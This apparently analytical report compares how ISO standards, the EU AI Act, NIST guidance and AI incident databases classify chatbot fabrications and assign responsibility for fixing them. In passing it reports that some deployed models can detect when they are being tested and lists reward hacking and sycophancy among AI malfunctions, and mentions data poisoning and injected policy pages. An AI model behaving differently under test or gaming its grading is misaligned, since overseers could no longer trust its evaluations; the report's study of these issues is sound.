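ISO and IEC also have a document on ethics, ISO/IEC TR 24368 from 2022, which AI Standards Hub lists as an "Overview of ethical and societal concerns". It is a technical report (TR), a type of ISO document that informs readers and contains no requirements. Its stated scope covers principles, processes and methods, and excludes advocating any particular set of values. The intended audience is technologists, regulators, interest groups and society at large.

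The report could help the ethics committee describe what is wrong with misleading a bereaved customer, but it would not require the committee to appoint an owner, estimate a failure rate or check a repair. This is the clearest contrast between ethics and quality in the ISO documents, but it only slightly supports keeping reliability failures out of ethics review. ISO technical reports contain no requirements, even when their subject is technical, and a company that wants enforceable ethical rules can put them into its ISO/IEC 42001 system.

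### Incident reports

An incident report starts with who or what was harmed. ISO/IEC 25870, now in preparation, will specify what such a report should contain. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of workshop slides by the standard's project editor, Garris, describes a working draft with a target date of October 2027. The draft has 36 data elements and builds on a 29-element reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

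The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system "that results or can result in harm", and it includes near misses. An invented refund rule causes an incident if a customer buys a ticket because of it and loses money, and a near miss if the customer checks the real policy first. All 20,000 invented policies a month could probably count as incidents, since any of them could mislead someone.

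It is unclear whether anyone would report these failures, because the draft leaves open when an organization must report, who must do it, who receives the report, and who should own and operate the reporting system. The largest group of data elements describes the harm, so two identical fabrications could produce very different reports if one cost a customer 10 dollars and the other 600. That makes sense for an incident report, but an engineer looking for the cause would want to group the two together.

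Garris and colleagues have also compared the draft with older reporting systems. These include the US Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch reports and MAUDE database for medical device problems, the EU regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's form for reporting an unsafe product. The comparison also covered two cybersecurity systems and the incident provisions of the EU AI Act and a California law on frontier AI.

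Medical reporting systems can cover harm and still treat a malfunction as a technical matter. US device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. A manufacturer that finds a faulty infusion pump before it hurts anyone may have to report it, and nobody has to decide first whether the company wronged a patient.

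### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns some of this into law, but mostly for high-risk systems. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. An ordinary refund assistant is probably not high-risk, so the Act's main duties on accuracy, quality management and corrective action would not apply to it.

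The Act does require ordinary chatbots to let people know that they are dealing with an AI, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For a company like Cursor with customers in the EU, this rule would address the complaint about the bot called "Sam", which better accuracy could not fix. The Act would leave the invented login policy to other law.

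Suppose a hiring tool summarizes 10,000 job applications a month and invents a fact, such as a lapsed nursing license, in 2% of the summaries. That would be 200 false summaries a month, and some of those applicants would miss out on a job because of them. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the tool must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and its provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The provider also needs a documented quality management system that defines the responsibilities of managers and staff. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool if it has reason to think the tool does not conform.

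These duties are not yet in force. After this year's amendments, the rules for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament research service briefing, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The rules were delayed partly because the supporting standards were late.

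The first of those standards, EN 18286, is now available and covers the quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it has legal effect as a harmonized standard from 14 October 2026. A provider that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, says the published standard is intended primarily for high-risk systems, though other providers can use it.

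The October 2025 European draft, prEN 18286, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, although details may have changed before publication. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations. The draft also removes the words "generally implied" from the general quality vocabulary's definition of a requirement, so an unwritten expectation is no longer enough to make a failure a nonconformity. An invented refund policy could therefore be a nonconformity in a company's ISO 9001 system but not in its system for the AI Act.

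The narrower definition still includes ethical matters, because the Act's requirements protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. If the hiring tool's false summaries mainly affect applicants with foreign diplomas, the provider can handle the inaccuracy and the discrimination in one quality system. The provider may also have to report a serious incident to the authorities, usually within 15 days, because that term includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

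The draft is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about measurement. Test plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for accepting a result. After release, the provider must define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The draft names four forms, which the hiring tool's provider could fill in as follows:

- a single event, such as one invented criminal record
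- a number of events over a period, such as five complaints in a week
- a drift in performance, such as a rate that has doubled since spring
- a tolerance, such as no more than one false summary per 1,000

A rate of 2% would be 20 times that last limit. The provider would then have to determine the extent and severity of the problem, a step the drafters added to the ISO/IEC 42001 sequence. That comes close to requiring an estimate of the failure rate. But the provider sets the limits, and a provider that chose 3% would find no breach in the same data.

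The draft also comes closest to requiring a proper owner. The provider must define responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system covered by its quality system. Top management must make resources available, and staff must review whether a corrective action worked. The draft does not require one person to hold the authority, control the budget and check the fix, so the official with authority over the hiring tool may still have to ask someone else to fund a fix.

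### What a certificate covers

A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its assistant invents 20,000 policies a month, because auditors certify the management system, not the assistant's accuracy. They check whether the company has assigned roles, assessed impacts and responded to nonconformities, usually by examining a sample of records. If managers allow invented policies in up to 3% of answers, a rate of 2% conforms, and the auditor may have nothing to record except perhaps a question about how the managers chose the limit.

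ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for certification bodies. It may make audits more consistent, but it does not replace evidence of what happens between audits.

Many companies have no AI governance program, let alone a certificate. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports research by BSI, the British standards body, in which 65% of business leaders believed that AI had brought tangible benefits to their organizations, but only 24% had an AI governance program. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has a commercial interest in reporting this gap. A governance program could be a full management system or a page of principles, and the figures don't show how these companies would classify an invented refund rule.

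### Where each document puts the invented policy

The table separates requirements from recommendations. For EN 18286 it follows the October 2025 draft, and for ISO 9001 the 2015 edition.

| Document | Category of the invented policy | Required owner | Required measure | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Lapse in functional correctness, under product quality | None | None; it supplies terms for measuring | None |
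| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Lapse in functional correctness | None; recommends "clear owners" | None; recommends tests and checks on live data, without thresholds | None |
| ISO 9001 | Nonconformity, even if the requirement is only implied | Whoever top management assigns | The company decides what to measure, but must monitor customer satisfaction | Correct the failure, remove its cause where needed, check the fix |
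| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nonconformity, or a concern that staff report | Whoever the company assigns | The company decides; it must document an impact assessment | Same as ISO 9001 for a nonconformity; a process for handling concerns if the company adopts that control |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | At most an ethical or societal concern | None | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 25870 (working draft) | Incident if it causes harm, near miss if it could have | None | Data elements describing the event, 36 at present | None |
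| EN 18286 | Nonconformity only if it breaks a stated regulatory requirement | Roles with defined decision-making authority | Acceptance criteria for tests and, as applicable, definitions of a breach, all set by the provider | Determine extent and severity, remove the cause where needed, check the fix, inform those affected as applicable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | Failure to meet the accuracy requirement, if accuracy falls below an appropriate level | The provider, which must define responsibilities for managers and staff | Declared accuracy levels and metrics | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
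| EU AI Act, ordinary chatbot | No specific category | None for accuracy | None for accuracy | None for accuracy; the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI |

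## How NIST frameworks classify AI failures

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidelines. Most of its AI guidance is voluntary. Between 2023 and 2026, its staff classified fabrication as a lack of validity, a risk to safety and fairness, an inherent error and a malfunction. They also linked it to misinformation, a word the White House has since told NIST to remove from its main AI framework. Because one agency produced all these classifications, differences in law or membership explain less of the variation among them than they would between ISO's classifications and the EU's.

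### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023 for organizations of every size and sector, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. "Valid and reliable" is the base of the framework's diagram because NIST considers it a necessary condition for trustworthiness. Safety, privacy, security, explainability and fairness sit above it. "Accountable and transparent" is beside them all because it relates to all the others.

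A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions. NIST took both definitions from ISO documents, so a quality manager would recognize them. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for trustworthiness, so by its reasoning, fairness and transparency can't make up for an assistant inventing a policy in 2% of its answers. Raji and colleagues similarly advise asking first whether a system works.

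But the base is still one item on a longer list, and a company could hand the whole list to a responsible-AI office, as it could with the European expert group's requirements. There is some support for doing this in the executive summary, which describes risk management as a key part of responsible AI and takes its definition of "professional responsibility" from ISO/IEC TR 24368, the ISO report on ethical concerns.

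The framework also has four functions, which organize the work. For the customer-service assistant they would look roughly like this:

- Govern: executives set policies and document who is responsible for which AI risks. This function applies at every stage.
- Map: the product team works out who uses the assistant and what could go wrong, for instance that bereaved customers buy tickets on its word.
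- Measure: analysts sample the answers and estimate the failure rate.
- Manage: the company decides whether to repair the assistant, restrict it or switch it off, and then follows up.

A biased hiring score would go through the same four functions of the framework as an invented refund rule. The characteristic describes what is wrong with the system and does not determine the procedure. The framework's wording therefore counts against the premise that a failure's category decides who owns it. Whichever characteristic is at stake, the framework recommends documenting roles and making someone responsible for deactivating a system that no longer performs as intended. Each organization sets its own tolerable failure rate, and a company can skip any of this because the framework is voluntary.

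### Confabulation in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a companion to the 2023 framework and covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them is confabulation, "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The term also covers answers that stray from the user's request or contradict something the system wrote earlier in the same conversation.

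The Profile lists "hallucination" and "fabrication" as everyday names for confabulation, and notes that some commenters object to both because they attribute human characteristics to machines. The same objection could be made to "confabulation", a term psychologists apply to people.

For each risk, the Profile lists the trustworthiness characteristics it affects. Confabulation affects four: validity and reliability, safety, explainability and fairness. A company learns little from the safety link, because the Profile attaches safety to most of the twelve risks, including environmental impacts. Explainability clearly applies, because a model can invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer.

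The reason for the fairness label is less obvious, and the section on confabulation doesn't give one. A likely reason appears under a different risk, harmful bias, where NIST warns that a model may perform worse in some dialects or in languages other than English. Suppose 80% of the assistant's million monthly answers are in English, and it invents a policy in 1% of those but in 6% of the rest. That makes 8,000 invented policies in English and 12,000 in other languages, for an overall rate of 2%. Analysts who saw only a reliability problem might report only the 2%. The fairness label gives them a reason to split the figure by language, so in this case an ethical category would lead to more measurement.

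The Profile also treats a model's false claim to be human as a possible confabulation. If a Cursor customer had asked "Sam" whether it was a person and it had said yes, that claim would belong in the same category as the invented login policy. The name is harder to classify. If the company chose it, it was a design decision and fits better under the separate risk of human-AI configuration, which includes people wrongly treating a system as human or relying on it too much.

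A footnote groups the twelve risks more broadly into malfunction, misuse and effects on society. Confabulation and harmful bias both fall under malfunction, so a company using this grouping could send bias, a plainly ethical problem, to its engineers along with the invented refund rules. NIST took the grouping partly from the international scientific report chaired by Bengio, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent support for it.

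### What the Profile asks companies to do

The Profile suggests about 200 actions. Three that concern confabulation show how much it leaves to the company:

- Set minimum thresholds for performance and review them when deciding whether to deploy. This calls for a threshold but supplies neither a number nor a metric.
- Check the sources and citations in the system's output, before deployment and during later monitoring. The share of citations that don't exist would be an obvious metric, but the action sets no limit on it.
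- Avoid judging performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. This has no metric or threshold either, although it would stop a manager from deciding on the strength of one customer's letter that the assistant is mostly fine, or mostly broken.

None of the three specifies who has the authority and budget to finish the work. NIST only labels groups of actions with the kinds of people they concern, such as governance staff or testers. That is reasonable in guidance meant for organizations as different as hospitals and airlines. The public working group that informed the Profile also concentrated on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents, but not on repair.

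A company could use the first action to set the quality-assurance route's limit of one invented policy per 1,000 answers. It could also write that performance must be "adequate" and claim to have followed the advice.

### Errors and attacks

NIST's computer security staff sort AI failures by whether someone caused them on purpose. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a presentation to a forum on software supply chains, divides AI risk into two categories. Adversarial risks come from people who deliberately disrupt, manipulate or misuse a model. Inherent risks include errors, hallucinations and flaws in the software or the platform that runs it.

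The presentation was about attacks, so it left inherent risks to other standards, naming only NIST's profile on secure software development for generative AI. That profile could help with an implementation flaw, but it is an odd standard to apply to an invented refund rule.

NIST keeps a separate catalogue of attacks, which it updates every year. NIST (2026) released the latest draft in November, with a glossary and two indexes of attacks, and invited comments until December 18. By comparison, the Profile's description of confabulation takes up about a page. The difference may reflect the subject as much as NIST's priorities, since attackers keep inventing techniques that need names.

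The division between errors and attacks is clearly defined but hard to apply to a complaint. Suppose the assistant promises a 60-day window because an outsider slipped a false page into its policy library. The customer gets the same wrong answer as before, and the clerk who opens the letter can't tell whether an attack or an error caused it. Engineers have to find the cause before anyone can assign the category, so the company must choose an owner for the problem without knowing its category.

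Vassilev also pointed out that no system can maximize all seven trustworthiness characteristics at once. For example, making a model harder to manipulate can reduce its accuracy. Organizations therefore have to set priorities.

### Monitoring systems after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues), published in March 2026 as NIST report AI 800-4, starts from what an operator would have to monitor. Most of the team worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests the most capable models. CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' remarks into themes, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

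The report mentions hallucination and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) as problems in systems already in use. Tests before release can miss such problems because the same input may produce different outputs and a laboratory can't reproduce everything customers do. Some models can also detect that someone is testing them.

Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring. Applied to the assistant, they would cover the following:

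| Monitoring category | What someone would watch |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the assistant still states the company's real policies |
| Operational | Whether it stays available and responds consistently across servers |
| Human factors | Whether customers get good answers and can tell what they are dealing with |
| Security | Whether outsiders can attack or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows the applicable rules, such as the EU duty to disclose that it is an AI |
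| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes "human flourishing" |

An invented policy belongs mainly under functionality. Ethics has no category of its own, and complaints about the name "Sam" would probably go under human factors or compliance. According to the report, monitoring grew out of ordinary quality assurance in software development, where teams have long used automated tests, but existing tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

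The report lists "Who monitors?" as an open question. Even a label as technical as "functionality" does not establish who is responsible for a failure. This weakens the comparison between ethics review and quality assurance, because a failure can have no one responsible for it under either label. The report records experts' views, including their repeated requests for more guidance, but does not try to settle the question or set requirements.

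### The May 2026 workshop on incidents

On May 14, 2026, NIST brought together specialists to discuss how organizations should respond when AI systems cause harm or come under attack. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed two categories of incident: attacks that compromise an AI system, and "misuse or malfunction", in which the system's use or failure harms someone. The slides list hallucinations first among the examples of malfunction. The others are sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm, breakdowns in settings such as critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting the way its task is graded.

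NIST planned to begin with two workstreams, one to update its cybersecurity guidance to deal with attacks on AI and one to recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction. Misuse and malfunction are an awkward pair because a company deals with misuse by finding and blocking the person responsible, but deals with a malfunction by repairing the system. A team trained to stop people from getting help with a bioweapon would have little to offer an airline whose chatbot gets the fares wrong.

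The proposed scope matters more for ordinary fabrication, because the misuse and malfunction workstream would concentrate on harm to national security and public safety. Fabrication is on NIST's agenda as a technical failure, but this choice of which harms matter would exclude most cases. An invented rule about carrying insulin might qualify, but an invented refund rule almost certainly would not, even if a missing policy page caused both.

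NIST's workshop also had a panel on roles and responsibilities, whose speakers included the director of the AI Incident Database and Garris, the project editor of ISO/IEC 25870. More than 400 people took part in the workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin announcing the resulting report, still lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as something to clarify in future work.

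When a company rents its model from a developer, either one may plausibly be responsible for fixing a failure. The developer could train the model to decline more often when it finds no policy, and the company could add the missing pages. Each can reasonably say the other should act, whether they call the problem a malfunction or an ethical concern.

### The order to revise the framework

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. This suggests another possible drawback of filing failures under value-laden headings. A new government may object to a heading and have it removed, and companies may then drop the procedures they attached to it.

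By early December 2026, more than sixteen months later, NIST had not announced a revised text. In a March briefing for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the revision as still to come. The framework's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still had a notice of the revision in June, and NIST's AI resource site had a similar one in August.

The passage on false output most at risk of deletion is in the Generative AI Profile. Under "information integrity", NIST warns that generative AI makes it easier to spread misinformation by accident, especially when the content comes from confabulations. Deleting that sentence would remove a link between one false answer and the spread of false information through society. NIST could instead keep the warning and replace "misinformation" with "false content". The definition of confabulation doesn't contain the word "misinformation" and could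 stay as it is. It is unclear whether the order applies to the Profile, since it names only the framework.

Validity and reliability may well remain unchanged. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a web page from a seller of risk-management templates, predicts that the four functions and their subcategories will stay largely intact and that NIST will change only the political framing. This is a vendor's forecast, but other evidence supports it. The framework's executive summary contains none of the three unwanted terms, although an editor might question "equitable" or "sustainability". NIST staff also kept discussing hallucinations in their March report and May slides, months after the order. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST wrote the Profile, but NIST still offered the Profile on its website in June 2026.

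The same Action Plan also called for AI incident response because systems may fail and disrupt critical services, and the May workshop was part of NIST's response. The plan thus ordered NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation but expand its work on system failures, which fits the idea that technical labels are politically safer. This is a single case, though, and two of the three subjects to be removed have little to do with fabrication. NIST also continued to use ethical language, publishing its monitoring category on "human flourishing" about eight months after the order, so the objection seems to have been to particular disputed words.

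Neutral words can become political as well. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a September 29 executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day but still linked to the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name. In its November report, NIST referred to the May workshop on "AI incident management" as a workshop on "SI incident management".

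*AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis by Dickey, describes the name change as a terminology problem for governance programs that leaves legal definitions alone for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". Renaming does less damage than deletion because the guidance survives, but engineers searching NIST's publications for advice on malfunctions now have to try both terms.

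## How incident databases classify AI failures

Incident databases classify failures that have already happened, whereas ISO and NIST write categories for failures an organization might have. The databases' editors work mostly from press reports and without access to the organization concerned. Their entries show how differently careful people can label the same event, but not whether a label changes who is responsible for fixing a failure, because the editors don't assign repairs.

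In August 2022, a colleague of Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, asked Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 "Who is a terrorist?" It named Schaake. The AI Incident Database lists her as the person harmed in *Incident 313*. A language model clearly produced this fabrication, so it is a better test case than the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer, which may have come from a script. Air Canada is still useful as a second case because the databases had to classify it without knowing what had produced the answer.

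### Three taxonomies in one database

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, often several about one incident, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the nonprofit that runs the database. Its founders chose the word "incidents" because "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" don't cover intended harm. The term therefore includes both deepfake scams and failures such as an AI system inventing a refund rule.

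McGregor also described records of failures and malfunctions as "politically challenging" because safety data can matter in product liability. A company needs these records to improve its product, but a claimant's lawyer could use them against it.

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, none of them official, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and found that only 214 had labels from a taxonomy of harms and 188 had labels from a taxonomy of causes.

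The taxonomy of causes, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), comes closest to what an engineer would want. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, an annotator reads the press reports and records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure contributed to the harm. The annotator marks each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable) and can attach the passage that supports it. This is a sensible way to handle news stories with little detail about how a system works.

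For the Schaake case, an annotator would probably enter "chatbot" as the goal, "transformer" (the design behind most language models) as the technology and "misinformation generation hazard" as the failure. That last label appears as a known failure in 36 incidents. GMF treats it as a technical cause, but it mostly restates the problem, and an engineer still has to find out why the chatbot produced the misinformation. With "generalization failure", the most common label at 68 incidents, the engineer at least has a reason to look at how real use differed from the training data.

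The Air Canada case is harder to label. If a language model wrote the bereavement answer, the same labels may fit. If the answer came from a script, the technology was "conditional logic", another GMF entry, and the mistake lay with whoever wrote the script or failed to update it. An annotator could mark both technologies as potential, but that would leave the cause unresolved.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built its taxonomy around harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), which compares incident classification schemes, explains that CSET separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. The taxonomy also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

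CSET labels the Schaake case an intangible harm. Jake Moffatt overpaid for a flight after Air Canada's chatbot gave him a wrong answer, so his case would probably count as a tangible harm, under financial loss. The two cases would therefore fall into different categories, although both involve false answers from chatbots. The Schaake record also gives two dates for the incident. The database lists August 25, while the CSET entry lists August 24 and does not mark it as an estimate.

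The third taxonomy comes from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a catalogue of risks described in earlier research. One part classifies risks by whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. The other part sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A language model applies both parts to the incidents.

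The Schaake case and the Air Canada case, *Incident 639* in the AI Incident Database, have identical MIT labels. The labels list AI as the main cause, the outcome as unintentional, the timing as after deployment, and the subdomain as "false or misleading information". The first label is doubtful for Air Canada, because an employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script, which would make a person the main cause. In 2026 the Air Canada record still had no CSET or GMF labels.

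### Misinformation or lack of capability

A fabrication fits two MIT subdomains equally well. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers AI systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, with potentially serious consequences. "False or misleading information" covers systems that inadvertently produce incorrect information, which can mislead users and "undermine their autonomy". An invented refund policy, for example, fits the first as a system failure and the second as a wrong to the person who believed it.

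The classifier has to choose one category for each incident. In a July 2026 snapshot of 988 classified incidents, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows 105 (about 11%) under false or misleading information and 253 (about 26%) under lack of capability or robustness. The false or misleading information category includes the Schaake and Air Canada cases; *Incident 464*, in which ChatGPT invented citations; and *Incident 470*, in which Bing's chatbot cited an earlier example of ChatGPT disinformation as if it were evidence. These four cases can't establish how the classifier treats every fabrication.

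According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents classified under lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share under false or misleading information has risen since 2022. This could mean that AI has become more capable and more misleading, or that language models may have brought a new kind of reliability failure that the classifier labels as misinformation.

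The second explanation probably accounts for part of the fall. Moving all 105 incidents into the larger group would raise its share from 26% to 36%, which is the most that reclassification could change the overall figure. The effect could be bigger in recent years, when more people were using chatbots. But reclassification can't explain how the fall began, since ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022.

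The growth of other kinds of incident probably matters more, because more fraud reports lower every other category's share even if the number of broken systems stays the same. The snapshot has 193 incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the tracker attributes around half of recently reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images.

Yearly counts for both subdomains would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that in an early year 40 of 100 incidents concern lack of capability and 5 concern false information, and that a few years later the figures are 50 and 40 out of 200. The capability share has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the combined share is still 45%, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the growth in incidents labelled as false information. If the later year has only 10 incidents of false information, the combined share falls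 to 30%, and most of the decline is real in the sense that other kinds of incident have grown faster than both groups.

Even the combined figure would depend on the classifier. A better test would be to ask experts to apply every label that fits to a sample of the misinformation cases. If they added "lack of capability" to 80 of 100 cases, most of the misinformation cases would also involve unreliable systems. Neither method would show whether AI fails more or less often per use.

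### Security, ethics or performance

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit, runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which collects evidence of how AI systems can fail. AVID's taxonomy has separate domains for security, ethics and performance, so users must decide whether a false answer is an ethics problem or a defect.

AVID classifies information leaks, model theft and poisoned training data as security failures, and toxic output as an ethics failure. Its performance domain covers shifting data and inaccurate models, but AVID's *Performance* page also lists privacy and safety there, where safety includes harm to someone's job prospects or social status. A company that sent everything in that domain to its engineers would therefore send them privacy leaks as well as misstated refund rules. The European expert group, by contrast, listed privacy as a requirement of its ethics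 guidelines.

AVID intended these domains for auditors. Its *Taxonomy Library* describes a separate view for developers, which sorts failures into six stages of development, from business understanding to deployment. Developers could file a missing page in a policy library under data preparation, regardless of anyone's view on the ethics of misleading a customer.

Whether misinformation falls under ethics or performance seems to depend on intent. 0DIN, a catalogue of attacks on language models, uses the AVID tag "deliberative misinformation", which belongs to ethics, for techniques such as poisoning a model's training data. The best evidence on unintended falsehoods comes from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses. One of its probes checks whether a model rejects false statements. This probe is tagged with AVID's code for accuracy, which belongs to performance.

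The evidence therefore favors filing an unintended false answer under performance, though only indirectly. Garak's developers chose the tag, and their probe tests whether a model goes along with someone else's false claim, not whether it invents a policy unprompted. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, AVID lets a record carry tags from several domains, so the same failure could also have an ethics tag.

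The probe also has a tag for an entry on a list of security risks from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. A company can therefore receive the same test result as a performance fault or as a security risk. If the company sorts incoming problems by tag, who sees the result first may depend on which list its software uses.

In 2026 AVID stopped treating its own taxonomy as the only one and began keeping a library of taxonomies. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that security teams think in severity scores, policy teams in regulatory categories and machine-learning engineers in stages of development. Each organization can now map the same records to its own taxonomy, so people who disagree about a failure's category no longer have to change the evidence about it. A company could do the same by keeping one record of each invented policy and letting the ethics office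 and the engineers label it separately. This would avoid splitting complaints between two lists.

The same update added 277 reports but stopped adding "vulnerabilities", AVID's term for general kinds of failure rather than single examples. Majumdar writes that the field has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The three failures he cites as typical of the new coverage are all security flaws, so fabrications may remain a small part of the database.

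### The OECD's monitor and its 29 criteria

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories automatically and uses AI to label them. Its *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) entry attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction or erroneous output" and links the case to four AI principles: accountability, robustness and digital security, transparency and explainability, and safety. MIT's classifier had to label the case as either a failure of capability or a problem of false information, but the OECD's could label the wrong answer as both a technical failure and a breach of broader principles. However, a label covering four principles gives a clerk little help in deciding where to send the case.

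The monitor separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could occur. In the OECD's *AI Chatbots Generate False Information, Leading to Real-World Harm* (2023), the classifier labeled a newspaper article about how often chatbots hallucinate a hazard because the article reported no specific harm. Under these definitions, anyone who counts only incidents will include one customer's loss but miss a measurement of how often the whole technology fails, which is the more useful figure.

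The OECD has also drawn up 29 criteria for people who report an incident themselves, and ISO's draft standard on incident reports builds on them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the criteria mainly cover when the incident happened, how people were using the system, how autonomously it was operating and whether several systems were involved. They also cover the kind and severity of harm and the groups affected, such as children, businesses or trade unions.

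The questions about cause are more detailed. Reporters say whether the AI caused the harm directly or contributed to it, and whether human error, intentional misuse or overreliance played a part. They can then describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, but a reporter might still choose "overreliance" because the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The airline and the customer could both fill in the form accurately and still suggest different remedies, such as a clearer warning or a corrected answer.

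The European Commission's draft template requires less information at first. It focuses on identifying the product and has plainly worded questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving the root cause for a later report. First reports may be vaguer as a result, but nobody has to pick a cause before an engineer has examined the failure.

The table compares how the schemes treat the two cases. "Recorded" means that a database has published the label, and "likely" means that the label follows from the scheme's definitions.

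| Scheme | BlenderBot names Schaake as a terrorist | Air Canada's chatbot misstates the fare rule |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Misinformation generation hazard (likely) | Depends on whether a language model or a script produced the answer |
| CSET | Intangible harm (recorded) | Tangible harm, financial loss (likely) |
| MIT | False or misleading information (recorded) | False or misleading information (recorded) |
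| AVID | Performance, accuracy (likely) | Performance, accuracy (likely) |
| OECD monitor | Incident if damage to a reputation is enough, otherwise a hazard (likely) | Incident involving four AI principles (recorded) |

Most of these differences are harmless because the schemes serve different purposes, such as identifying what broke or who was hurt. Disagreement between people using the same scheme is more worrying, because the category then depends partly on who classified the incident.

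### Two experts, ten incidents

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using only the incident reports. They applied five schemes: severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, causal labels, domain and subdomain. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus.

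For severity and EU risk level, whose categories run from low to high, the researchers used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the disagreement between two reviewers with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so ratings three steps apart count nine times as much as ratings one step apart. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level, which count as "fair" and "moderate" on the usual scale. On severity, their weighted disagreement was still 69% of what chance would have produced.

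These figures are rough because the reviewers rated only ten incidents. The severity score rests on 100 ratings, since they rated ten types of harm for each incident, but the EU score rests on ten. For the domains and subdomains, a disagreement on one incident lowers the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. If two reviewers agreed on eight of the ten incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would be about 49% to 94%.

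The sample has even fewer cases relevant to fabrications. It included one incident from each of MIT's seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so one case came from the misinformation domain and two came from the domain that contains lack of capability. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence on whether experts would agree about which of those two domains an invented policy belongs to.

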